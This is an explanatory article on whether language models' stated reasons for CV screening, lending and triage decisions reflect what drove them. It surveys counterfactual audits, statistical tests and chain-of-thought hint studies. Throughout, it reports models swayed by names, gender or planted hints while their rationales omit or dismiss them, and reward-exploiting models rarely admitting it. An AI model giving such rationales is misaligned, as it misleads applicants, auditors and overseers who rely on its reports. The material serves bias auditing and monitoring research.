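# Do the reasons language models give for screening and triage decisions reflect what drove them?

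## What does it mean for a model's stated reason to be faithful?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one word or word fragment at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous quantity of earlier writing. Recruiters now use these models to sort job applicants, and researchers have tested them on loan applications, university admissions and emergency triage. A model can also write a reason, or rationale, for each decision. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it reflects what drove the decision. Faithfulness matters because the rationale may be the only account of the decision that the applicant, or the recruiter who signs it off, ever reads.

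### From file to decision

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) describes a CV screening system whose steps apply to the other settings with little change. Intake software collects the application and extracts its text. The organisation supplies the job requirements and the screening rules, such as which qualifications are mandatory. The software combines all of this into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and the model returns a judgement. The system records the judgement and any rationale, and a human reviewer or an automatic rule then moves the applicant forward or ends the process. A bank would use a credit history in place of the CV, and a hospital would use a list of symptoms and vital signs.

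Whether a stated reason is faithful can depend on the form of the judgement it explains. Roy and colleagues tested six forms: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a rubric that marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear, a choice between two candidates, and a ranking of four. In one test for a software engineering job, they deleted three required qualifications from a CV. The average score MiniMax-M3 gave the CV fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted it every time. A rationale that cited those three qualifications would correctly explain the score but not the decision to shortlist.

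Some applicants get no rationale at all. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, distinguish between retrieving candidates from a database and later ranking and assessing them. An applicant whom the retrieval step misses never reaches the part of the system that writes reasons.

### Where the rationale comes from

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used two kinds of prompt in a hiring experiment. With one, they told the model to answer only "Yes" or "No", and with the other, to give a sentence or two of reasoning first.

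A model's decision about a candidate and its stated reason are both generated text. The model answers "Yes" because that word was more probable than "No", and everything in the prompt affects that calculation, including the work history, the layout and the name at the top. It then writes a sentence about the candidate's strong experience for a similar reason: those words are likely at that point in that kind of document. No step in between identifies which details determined the answer and passes them to the explanation.

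Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt the explanations models give for their predictions, first because the same process generates both and has no access to information about how the prediction came about. That may be a little too strong. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, point out that because the same network produces both texts, the explanation could in principle draw on whatever produced the decision, or simulate it. A faithful rationale is therefore possible, but the procedure does nothing to require one.

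The timing of the rationale also matters. A chain of thought is reasoning text that the model writes before its answer. Each new word depends on the words already there, so a chain of thought can change the answer, but it may not include everything else that did. For example, the applicant's name is still in the prompt when the model writes its final "Yes" or "No", and the name can influence that word directly or by biasing the earlier reasoning.

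A post-hoc explanation comes after the decision, so it cannot have caused it, but it can still correctly identify what did. However, once the model has answered "No", that word is part of the text it has to continue, and the most likely continuation is an argument for that answer.

Many recent models produce long reasoning that the provider hides, showing users only a summary or the answer. The reason on a recruiter's screen may then be a condensed version of the hidden text or a new explanation that the model wrote with its answer, and either can omit a factor that the hidden reasoning openly mentioned. Publishing the hidden text would expose such omissions, but it would not make the text a record of the model's computation. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) treats a chain of thought as an output that people can monitor, without assuming that it records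 what happened inside the model, and this is a sensible default for every kind of rationale.

### Faithful, plausible, accurate, fair

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale accurately reports what influenced the decision. Plausibility is how convincing the rationale is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insisted on separating the two because people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. Anyone who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation, so readers who rate one as good are rating its plausibility. The worst case they describe is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and believes it gives the model's actual reasons. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) warns that demand for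 friendlier explanations pushes developers towards plausibility, possibly at the expense of faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg also wanted faithfulness to be a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so none would meet a strict yes-or-no standard.

Even if faithfulness is a matter of degree, it depends on how we read the stated reason. Suppose the rationale for accepting an applicant is "strong experience". This could mean that the experience was enough to get the applicant in, or that the applicant would have failed without it. If the applicant has a long career and an excellent degree, either of which would have sufficed, the rationale is true on the first reading and false on the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that standard measures of faithfulness differ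 on choices like this one, and can even rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure must depend partly on the setting in which people use the explanation.

Accuracy and fairness are both properties of the decision. A decision is accurate if the model picks the better-qualified candidate or sends the sicker patient in first. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) examined accuracy separately from group differences and found that many models could not consistently select the more qualified candidate. A decision is fair if it does not treat people differently for a trait that should not count. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, whether or not it is unfair, which depends on the task. One model they tested favoured applicants with better Spanish, which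 makes sense for an interpreter's job but less sense for a warehouse job.

These properties come apart, and a few cases show how.

A biased decision can have a faithful rationale. Madsen and colleagues cite Amazon's 2018 finding that listing a women's chess club on a CV counted against applicants in hiring, while listing a plain chess club counted in their favour. If a model with the same preference gave the rationale "marked down for women's chess club", that rationale would describe the bias accurately and make it easy to catch.

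A fair decision can come with an unfaithful stated reason. A lending model might refuse an applicant because debt payments take 60% of her income, and refuse anyone else in that position, but give "short employment history" as the reason. The decision doesn't discriminate against her, but the stated reason may lead her to spend two years in the same job, reapply with the same debts and be refused again.

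A stated reason can also be true but have had no effect on the decision. For example, a rationale may cite an applicant's engineering degree when the model would have accepted him without it. This is hard to spot because comparing the rationale with his file only confirms that he has the degree. Roy and colleagues checked whether stated reasons agreed with the evidence in the CV, and they say explicitly that agreement does not establish faithfulness to the model's internal computation. Conversely, a chain of thought can mention a detail without citing it as a reason, such as when it opens by copying out the applicant's name. Arcuschin and colleagues do not count such bare repetition as disclosure.

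Faithfulness is also independent of accuracy. If a triage model sends a woman with a heart attack to the waiting room because she is 34, and gives her age as the reason, its explanation is faithful even though its decision is dangerously wrong.

### One pair of CVs

Suppose a model screens two CVs for the same job that are identical except for the applicant's name, which is Daniel Wright on one and Darnell Wright on the other. The model accepts Daniel for "strong experience" and rejects Darnell for "limited depth". Researchers call these two versions of one file a counterfactual pair, and they call the detail that differs a cue. The pair is discordant because the decisions differ.

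Both phrases describe the same career. Either could be partly right, since the experience may well have counted in Daniel's favour. But neither can explain why only one of the men got an interview, because their experience was equal.

Karvonen and Marks give a real example of such a pair. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, one CV under two names, Tamika Williams (she/her) and Todd Baker (he/him), for information technology jobs at Meta with 20 interview places and more than 200 applicants. The model accepted Williams and rejected Baker. Each rationale seems reasonable on its own, and the two list nearly the same strengths: about twenty years in IT, a degree in electrical engineering, experience as a supervisor, and volunteer work. They also share their main concerns, a military background and a CV that could look more polished. The model wrote that Williams's "core IT skills are transferable",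 but that the same background and format "might not put him in the top tier" when the candidate was Baker.

It is tempting to stop there and conclude that the name decided the matter. One pair cannot carry that conclusion.

Most deployed models pick their words partly at random, so a borderline CV can pass on one reading and fail on the next. If the model accepts a file with probability p, two readings of the identical file disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.9 and 50% when p is 0.5. Now suppose the chance of acceptance is 55% under one name and 45% under another. Readings under different names disagree 0.55 × 0.55 + 0.45 × 0.45 = 50.5% of the time, while two readings under the same name disagree 49.5% of the time. A large effect of ten percentage points therefore raises the disagreement rate by only one point. *Instability Floors* (2026) gives the general rule that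 a name raises the disagreement rate above the model's own noise by only the square of its effect on the chance of acceptance.

Outputs can still vary between runs when the model is set to choose the most probable word every time (a "temperature" of zero). *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, therefore ran the same 500 cases through a model twice at that setting to see how often the decision changed when the input had not. If a system were perfectly repeatable, a discordant pair would prove that changing the name changed the output for that file. It would not show that race was the reason, since another name with the same associations might have produced the opposite decision. The effect could also be tiny, because moving the probability of "Yes" from just above one half to just below it changes the answer to "No" on every run.

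Changes that have nothing to do with race or gender can also reverse decisions. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) rewrote CVs in a different style or layout while holding the qualifications fixed. The models, which were small and older, changed between 28.5% and 45.6% of their verdicts on which of two candidates was stronger. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) found that two stylistic versions of one consumer complaint received different monetary decisions only 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Even at the lower rate, someone looking for striking pairs would find plenty.

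Over many files, discordant pairs caused by noise should split about equally between the two directions, so an imbalance is evidence of a real influence. The imbalance is usually slight. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used more than 24,000 paired job postings per model. For OpenAI's models, it reports a racial gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white applicants in a 2023 model, 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in a 2024 model, and no detectable gap in 2026. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage, and none of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction. In their ranking task, being listed first helped a candidate at least as much as any demographic difference they measured.

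So the Wright pair illustrates what an unfaithful rationale would look like. Showing that a model produces unfaithful rationales requires many pairs, repeated runs, and a check on what the rationales cite.

### Who relies on the rationale

An applicant reads a rationale to find out what to change, or whether to contest the decision. *Zara* (2025) describes a hiring system, already in use, that interviews candidates, writes assessments for recruiters and offers candidates feedback. If "limited depth" played no part in Darnell Wright's rejection, he could spend a year acquiring depth without addressing what led to it.

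An auditor who searches rationales for references to race or gender assumes that a factor that influenced the decision would appear in the text. A court may have to decide whether an employer's stated reason was the real one. US consumer credit law already requires lenders to explain a refusal, and Shanklin and colleagues argue that both the rules and their purpose call for reasons that reflect the actual basis of the decision.

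The case is less obvious for the human reviewer inside the organisation. A clinician needs to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, which is a question about faithfulness. But a recruiter might treat the rationale as an argument and check it against the CV, as they would a colleague's memo. Herrewijnen and colleagues favour this use because an argument can help a person think whatever its origin, though they concede that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The two CVs also show why the check is weaker than it looks. A recruiter who compares "limited depth" with Darnell Wright's file will probably find something to support it and confirm the rejection, but the same recruiter would have found the strong experience in Daniel's copy.

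## How can one test whether a stated reason drove the decision?

Comparing a rationale with the CV shows only whether the stated reason is true. To learn whether it affected the decision, someone has to change the file and run the model again, as all the main tests do. Some tests check whether the factors cited in the rationale affected the decision, and others look for factors that affected it but that the rationale omits. Both are necessary because a rationale can cite only factors that mattered and still omit one that mattered just as much.

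### A pair of files and a check for mention

The most common test repeats the Wright comparison over many files. The tester counts the pairs in which the decisions differ and checks how often the rationales in those pairs mention the cue. If the cue shifts decisions in one direction and the rationales seldom mention it, they omit something that affected the decisions. The test does not show whether the reasons they do give had any effect.

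For about fifty years, social scientists have studied human employers using matched applications, a method called a correspondence experiment. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, applied the method to language models with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, because a women's college or a historically Black one could have revealed the original applicant's gender or race. They masked other details that might contradict the new identity, such as mentions of a husband or wife.

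Finally, they asked the models to state the race and gender of the invented applicants, and in most cases the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. This check is worth copying because, without it, a finding of no effect could mean either that the model ignored race or that the edit failed to signal it.

The measured rate at which models mention a planted hint depends heavily on what counts as a mention, so the rate means little unless the counting rule is reported with it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three detectors to the same reasoning texts, taken from 10,276 cases in which a model had switched its answer to match a hint. A search for set phrases found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of language-model judges for the cases the search missed raised this to 82.6%. A separate judge, Claude Sonnet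 4, decided whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, and counted 69.7%. For hints that appealed to someone's opinion, the search and panel together gave 97.3% and Claude gave 53.9%, mostly because the models brought up the opinion without visibly relying on it. One model ranked first of twelve under the search and panel but seventh under Claude.

### Asking the model what would change its decision

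An earlier approach lets the model choose the change. Madsen and colleagues illustrated it with a biology graduate whom Llama 2, a 2023 model, rejected for a senior software job. They asked the model to make an edit to the CV, of five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes, and it replaced "Bachelor in Biology" with "BSc in CS". When they gave it the edited CV in a new session, it answered yes. In the old session, the model might have answered yes only because the conversation already contained a request for a CV that would earn a yes.

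In two variants of the test, the model either lists or blacks out the words its answer depends on. If it has identified them correctly, it should be unable to answer once they are removed. The experiments used film reviews and reading exercises, and the results varied so much by model, task and type of explanation that Madsen and colleagues advised against trusting self-explanations in general. They also noted that a failure is weaker evidence than a success, because a differently worded request might have produced an explanation that passed.

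Even when a model correctly names a change that would reverse its prediction, the answer may reveal little about what drove that prediction, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They had models make predictions from tables of data on income, house prices and heart disease. The tables were small enough to collect a model's prediction for every possible entry, so the researchers knew the smallest change that would reverse any of them. When they asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, OpenAI's o3 always found one. But when the change had to raise the predicted price of a house above $1.5 million, 46% of the time o3 proposed the biggest house in the data, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. That change reverses the prediction without showing which feature had kept the price down. When the researchers asked for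 the smallest change that would work, the models usually changed too little. On the income data, the average share of proposals that worked fell from 97% to 36%.

The test also covers only the changes the model proposes. If the model rejects Darnell Wright's CV, says three more years of experience would have changed the decision, and then accepts the CV with those years added, the explanation passes, even though changing his name to Daniel might have worked just as well.

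### Deleting the stated reasons

Deletion tests start from the parts of the file that the rationale cites. Call those parts R, and let s be the probability that the model gives its original decision. Shanklin and colleagues set out two standard scores, which come from earlier work by DeYoung and colleagues:

- sufficiency = s(whole file) − s(only R)
- comprehensiveness = s(whole file) − s(file without R)

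If a rationale is faithful, the cited parts alone should come close to reproducing the decision (a low sufficiency score), and removing them should weaken the decision (a high comprehensiveness score).

To see how the two can disagree, take an engineer whose file lists experience, a degree and a licence, and whom the model accepts with a probability of 0.90. The probabilities after each deletion might look like this:

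| Reason cited | Only this part left | This part deleted | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Degree | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

"Experience" is the more faithful rationale by sufficiency, and "degree" is the more faithful by comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct, since experience does more on its own, but removing the degree does more harm because it works together with the licence. Comprehensiveness shows which loss would hurt the engineer most.

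Deletion produces strange files. A recruiter would never submit a CV cut down to one line, and the model may be reacting to that strangeness. Madsen and colleagues tried to limit this problem by putting a visible redaction marker in each gap and letting the model answer "unknown".

A harder problem, at least for screening, is that many reasons for rejection refer to something missing. If the reason is "limited depth", the tester has no passage to delete, as there would be for an engineering degree. Even a good score on both measures would not rule out that the candidate's name influenced the decision.

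### Comparing effects with mentions

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) combined the two lines of testing by measuring how much every concept in a question influenced the answer, whether or not the explanation cited it. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it picked the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, traits and age, but never gender.

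The method first measures how much the answer probabilities change when a second model rewrites the question to change or remove one concept. This "causal concept effect" is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For each possible answer, the method multiplies the new probability by the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, then adds up the results. If a concept has several alternative values, the method averages over them. An edit that leaves the probabilities unchanged scores zero. The gender swap scores 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

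The second measurement is the share of explanations, across the original and edited questions, that present the concept as influential. That share was zero for gender. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two measurements across all the concepts in the question. It approaches 1 when the model most often cites the concepts that matter most.

Another of their questions describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asks which is generally incompetent. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited it. They always cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. A third concept, the event they had signed up for, had little effect and was never cited. Across these three concepts, the correlation between effect and how often the explanations cited the concept is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34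 because they pool information across questions to steady the estimate. Even with pooling, their 90% interval runs from −0.92 to 0.28, so a score for a single decision is very rough.

Unlike the pair test, this test catches both padding (citing concepts that had little influence) and omission (leaving out concepts that did). Its weakness is that it produces a single score, which doesn't show what kind of influence the explanations hide. GPT-3.5 scored higher than GPT-4o across 30 such questions (0.75 against 0.56, with widely overlapping intervals), yet its explanations more often hid social bias. GPT-4o's more often hid a tendency to decline to choose when the question mentioned a social group. The test also measures the size of a concept's effect but not its direction, so it doesn't show whom the concept helps. It also assumes that the tester can change one concept while holding the rest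 fixed, which is difficult for related concepts such as age and years of experience.

### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

A tester who swaps names will never discover that a model rewards formal prose. Arcuschin and colleagues built an automated pipeline that proposes the cues as well as testing them. It works as follows:

1. Software sorts the files into ten groups by similarity and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 files and proposes concepts that might sway a biased reader. It sees none of the decisions.
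2. A second model writes two edited versions of each file for each concept, one that strengthens the concept and one that weakens or removes it.
3. A third model rates up to 100 pairs per concept, from 1 to 5, on how cleanly they isolate it. A concept survives if at least 75% of those pairs score 4 or 5.
4. The model under test decides on the unedited files. The pipeline drops any concept that the model cites in more than 30% of these rationales.
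5. The model decides on the edited pairs, starting with 200 files and adding more in stages. A detector reads the rationales for the discordant pairs and drops the concept if the mention rate exceeds 30%.
6. McNemar's test, which the worked example below sets out, checks whether the discordant pairs lean in one direction.

Testing many concepts produces false positives. If a hundred concepts have no effect, about five will still test as significant at the usual 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of concepts, so with 70 concepts, each needs a p-value below about 0.0007 to count as significant.

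Checking the results at every stage also creates false alarms, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. The pipeline therefore requires much stronger evidence early on, following the O'Brien-Fleming rule from clinical trials. A test that needs a z-score of 1.96 on the full data needs 1.96 divided by the square root of the fraction used so far, which is 3.92 after a quarter of the files and 2.77 after half. The pipeline also stops testing a concept once it has at least 25 discordant pairs and less than a 1% chance of reaching significance. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third.

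A rationale mentions a concept if it cites it as a justification, whether directly, by paraphrase or by implication. Dismissing the concept also counts, so calling gender "not a factor" is a mention of gender. This suits a tool that looks for influences a reader would have no reason to suspect, since a dismissal at least raises the subject. But if gender did shift the decision, the dismissal is false, and arguably worse than not mentioning gender at all. So although a low mention rate is evidence of omission, a high one is not evidence of honesty. The paper is inconsistent about dismissals, because it describes one model's remarks that an applicant's heritage was irrelevant to a loan as cases where the detector triggered too easily, although its own definition counts them as mentions.

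Up to 30% of pairs are allowed to mention the cue, mainly because the detector makes mistakes. It agreed with human readers on 84 of 100 test cases, and usually erred by flagging a mention they did not see. The exact threshold is not very important, because most concepts had mention rates either near zero or above one half. Only 8.2% of concepts with discordant pairs had rates between 20% and 40%.

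To test the whole pipeline, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain loan applicants and either hide the preference or state it. The pipeline caught 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and correctly set aside all 40 stated ones. But the researchers had told the model to "always" approve or reject on the hidden criterion, and a bias that large is far easier to find than a shift of three percentage points. In five runs of the pipeline on one model's loan decisions, a gender bias appeared every time but an ethnicity bias only twice, so failure to find an influence is weak evidence that there is none.

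### A worked example

Imagine a test of one cue on 1,000 pairs, with these results:

| | Accept without the cue | Reject without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Accept with the cue | 480 | 42 |
| Reject with the cue | 18 | 460 |

The model accepts 522 of 1,000 applicants with the cue and 498 without it, so the effect is 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test leaves out the 940 pairs in which the two decisions agree and compares the number of applicants accepted only with the cue (b = 42) with the number accepted only without it (c = 18). The statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c) = (42 − 18)²/60 = 9.6, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. If the cue had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 500 tests.

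Pairing makes the test far more sensitive. If the tester had treated these as two unrelated groups of 1,000, with acceptance rates of 52.2% and 49.8%, the p-value would have been about 0.28. Arcuschin and colleagues use a formula for confidence intervals that ignores the pairing, which probably explains why 17 of the 52 biases they report have 95% intervals that include zero.

The number of flips, by contrast, shows very little, because noise alone could easily produce 60 flips in 1,000. That is a rate of 6%, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier measurement in which a clinical system changed its action in 8.7% of reruns where nothing had been changed, and in 17.9% for one type of decision.

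Sixty random flips should divide into roughly 30 and 30, with a difference between the two counts of typically about √60, or 8. The observed split of 42 to 18 is a difference of 24, which noise would not usually produce. If a noisier model gave 162 flips one way and 138 the other, the effect would still be 2.4 points, but the evidence would be weaker because the same difference would come from five times as many flips. The statistic would fall to 576/300 = 1.92 and the p-value would rise to about 0.17.

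The tester has to make sure nothing else pushes the flips in one direction. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found that swapping the order of the answer options reversed 38% to 73% of choices by some small models, while rerunning the audit with a different random shuffle changed only 0.52% of decisions overall. If a model compares two candidates side by side and the one with the cue always comes first, a preference for the first option will look like a preference for the cue.

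It also helps to measure how much the overall rate drifts between identical runs. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measured an average drift of 1.1 percentage points in triage choices, compared with shifts of 15.0 points from the influences under study. An effect of 2.4 points would be only about twice the drift.

The tester next checks whether the rationales mention the cue. Six of the 60 discordant pairs (10%) contain a rationale that cites it, well under the 30% threshold. The cue therefore qualifies as an unstated influence if it was the only one the tester examined. If it was one of 70, the pipeline would not report it, because its p-value of 0.002 is above the corrected threshold of 0.0007. The result survives correction for at most 25 cues.

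The 10% figure is also less damning than it looks. Some of those 60 flips are noise, and a rationale doesn't need to mention a cue that had no effect. If the cue caused only 24 of the flips, and all six mentions were among those, the model disclosed the cue's influence in 25% of the cases it affected.

### Which applicants did the cue affect?

The table is not enough to answer this, because very different situations produce the same table. The 42 applicants who got in only with the cue are therefore not necessarily the ones who benefited from it.

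In one scenario, the cue determines the outcome for 24 applicants. The model accepts another 72 half the time regardless of the cue, and the rest are clear cases. Of the 72, about 18 should be accepted only with the cue and about 18 only without it, so the expected totals are 42 accepted only with the cue and 18 only without it. Only 24 of the 42 were accepted because of the cue, and the table doesn't show which ones.

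In the other, the cue raises the chance of acceptance from 40% to 60% for each of 120 borderline applicants. The expected counts are 120 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 43 flips from rejection to acceptance and 120 × 0.4 × 0.4 ≈ 19 in the other direction, which gives almost the same table. But the cue affected all 120 applicants, and about half of them don't appear among the flips because they received the same decision both times.

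The audit shows that the cue affected decisions in the group. *Instability Floors* points out that to estimate the effect on one person, the tester has to run that person's file many times in each version. Telling a 40% chance of a favorable decision from a 60% chance with reasonable reliability takes roughly 95 runs of each version. Even then, the result is only a difference in probability, and an applicant with a 60% chance can still be turned down.

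A single flipped decision is enough evidence only if the system is perfectly repeatable. Even then, *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) treats the flip as evidence of influence within the model, not of causation in the real world.

The group result can also hide a cue's effect. If a cue helps 30 applicants and harms 30 others, perhaps because it suits one kind of job and not another, McNemar's statistic is zero because the two counts are equal. The audit would then report no effect, even though the cue changed 60 decisions.

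### When the edit changes more than the cue

The two files often differ in more than the cue, although everything so far assumes they don't. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 167 of 257 concepts for the hiring task after a quality check. To test for a preference for long CVs, for example, the editing model cut each job description in one version to a sentence, which also removed achievements. To test the effect of school prestige, it replaced Harvard with a community college, but it also changed the bachelor's degree to an associate degree. A model that preferred the Harvard version might have been responding to the higher degree rather than the school.

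The check is a language model's judgement. A human rater's score was within one point of the model's on 80% of 75 pairs, but one point can separate a pass from a fail. The results also depend on how an edit is worded. When the researchers generated the same edits three times, one measure of a preference for women came out at 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 percentage points.

Some edits create people who are unlikely to exist. One loan application in the study combines the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a student profile describes someone who graduated second in the class with a mediocre grade average. A model may react to the oddity, and if the same version is usually the odder one in each pair, that reaction will shift decisions in one direction, as a real preference would.

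A single cue can also have several meanings. Arcuschin and colleagues had found that one model preferred Spanish speakers. To test whether this preference was about language skills or ethnicity, they tried other languages on four more models. Adding fluent Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5 percentage points, while adding French changed it by −0.5 to 2 points. That hints at an ethnic association, but none of the effects remained significant after correction, and Mandarin had the largest effect on one model.

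Names have the same problem, because a first name can suggest social class, age or region as well as race, and a gap between two names might reflect any of these. Using several names per group reduces the influence of any single name. Gaebler and colleagues used 20 for each combination of race and gender, choosing those that most strongly signalled the group. But if the most distinctive names in one group also tend to suggest poorer parents, averaging over 20 of them leaves the class difference in place. Separating race from class would require names that vary in class within each racial group.

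A model may still use race even if changing the names on applications doesn't change its decisions. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious signals from the applications and could still predict race and gender quite accurately from what was left. A model could pick up the same information from an applicant's work history or way of speaking, and a test that changes only the name would not detect this.

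## How often do models omit a planted cue, and what does the omission prove?

Most measurements of how often models omit an influence come from quiz questions. Multiple-choice questions work well because the tester can plant a hint towards one wrong answer and see whether the model switches to it. If it does, the tester checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

### Hints and mention rates

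Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models a few worked examples before each question and, in one version, reordered the options in those examples so that the correct one was always "A". In another, the user's message suggested an answer as the user's own guess. The models' answers shifted towards the planted cue, but their explanations did not mention it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, describe the models as reading the evidence selectively to reach conclusions that seemed settled in advance.

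Later reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested two of them with six types of hint. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, though Young's companion paper on scoring reports the 39% for hints that appeal to someone's opinion. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates a little, then stopped helping. Models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

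Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. The five written hints produced the 10,276 switched answers that Young used to compare detectors, with acknowledgements in 69.7% by Claude Sonnet 4's count and 82.6% by the phrase search and panel. By Claude's count, the models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and their size hardly predicted where they fell. The type of hint mattered a great deal:

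| What the hint claimed | Switched answers | Mention rate (Claude) | Mention rate (search and panel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
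| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Chance may partly explain the lowest mention rate. Young tried each hint 5,976 times, and the sixth, which only moved the target option to position A, produced 186 switches, or about 3%. That is a rough upper limit on how often a model picks a particular wrong answer by chance. If 186 of the 650 switches in the top row happened by chance, and none of those chains of thought mentioned the hint, the mention rate among the rest would be about 50%, still the lowest of the five.

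The two scorers disagreed most about the professor cue. In 883 cases, the search and panel counted an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened twice. A bare mention of the professor is useful to someone searching for suspicious influences. But a reader who takes the explanation at face value will think the professor agreed with the model, when the model had changed its answer to match the professor's.

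A single acknowledgement rate means little, as the results for DeepSeek-R1 show. Chen and colleagues reported that the model acknowledged hints 39% of the time, while Young's two scorers gave 74.8% and 94.8%. To explain his higher rates, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. These figures cover only the reasoning text, and the answers that users see mentioned the hints much less often.

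Mention rates can also change when developers train models to reason more briefly, which makes them cheaper to run. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small models to do this and used another model to detect planted influences from the chain of thought alone. When the influence was the user's own views, detection barely declined, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. When medical questions included a misleading sentence such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer", detection declined under the tightest length limit, with the score for one model falling from 0.87 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

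The shortened reasoning hid the influence in two ways. One model mentioned the cue less often, and the monitor classified 40% of its responses as ignoring the cue, up from 6% before training. Another mentioned the cue but presented it as support for a clinical argument, writing for instance that colleagues "correctly identify osteosarcoma". The share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. A phrase search would detect only the second kind of response.

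### Unfaithful or incomplete?

The case for treating omission as unfaithfulness is that an explanation cannot account for a changed answer if it leaves out the hint that changed it. If two versions of a question differ only in the hint, and the answers differ by more than chance, the hint caused the difference. The standard scoring rule reflects this view by counting every unmentioned hint that changed an answer as a failure.

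Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that this confuses an incomplete explanation with a false one. Many parts of a model contribute to an answer at once, and a few sentences cannot report them all. An explanation could be right about everything it lists and still omit the hint.

They first repeated the standard test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the relevant chains of thought as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the chains classed as unfaithful. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had affected it. This happened in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. In another test, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed. For one model, at least half of the chains of thought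 they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

The researchers also used causal mediation analysis to measure how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. In an invented example, a model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time without the hint. If the researchers add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, the figure rises to 25%, and that 15-point rise is the direct effect. If they instead leave the hint out but paste in the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, the figure rises to 30%, and that 20-point rise is the indirect effect. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for every small model and dataset, even though none of this reasoning mentioned the hint.

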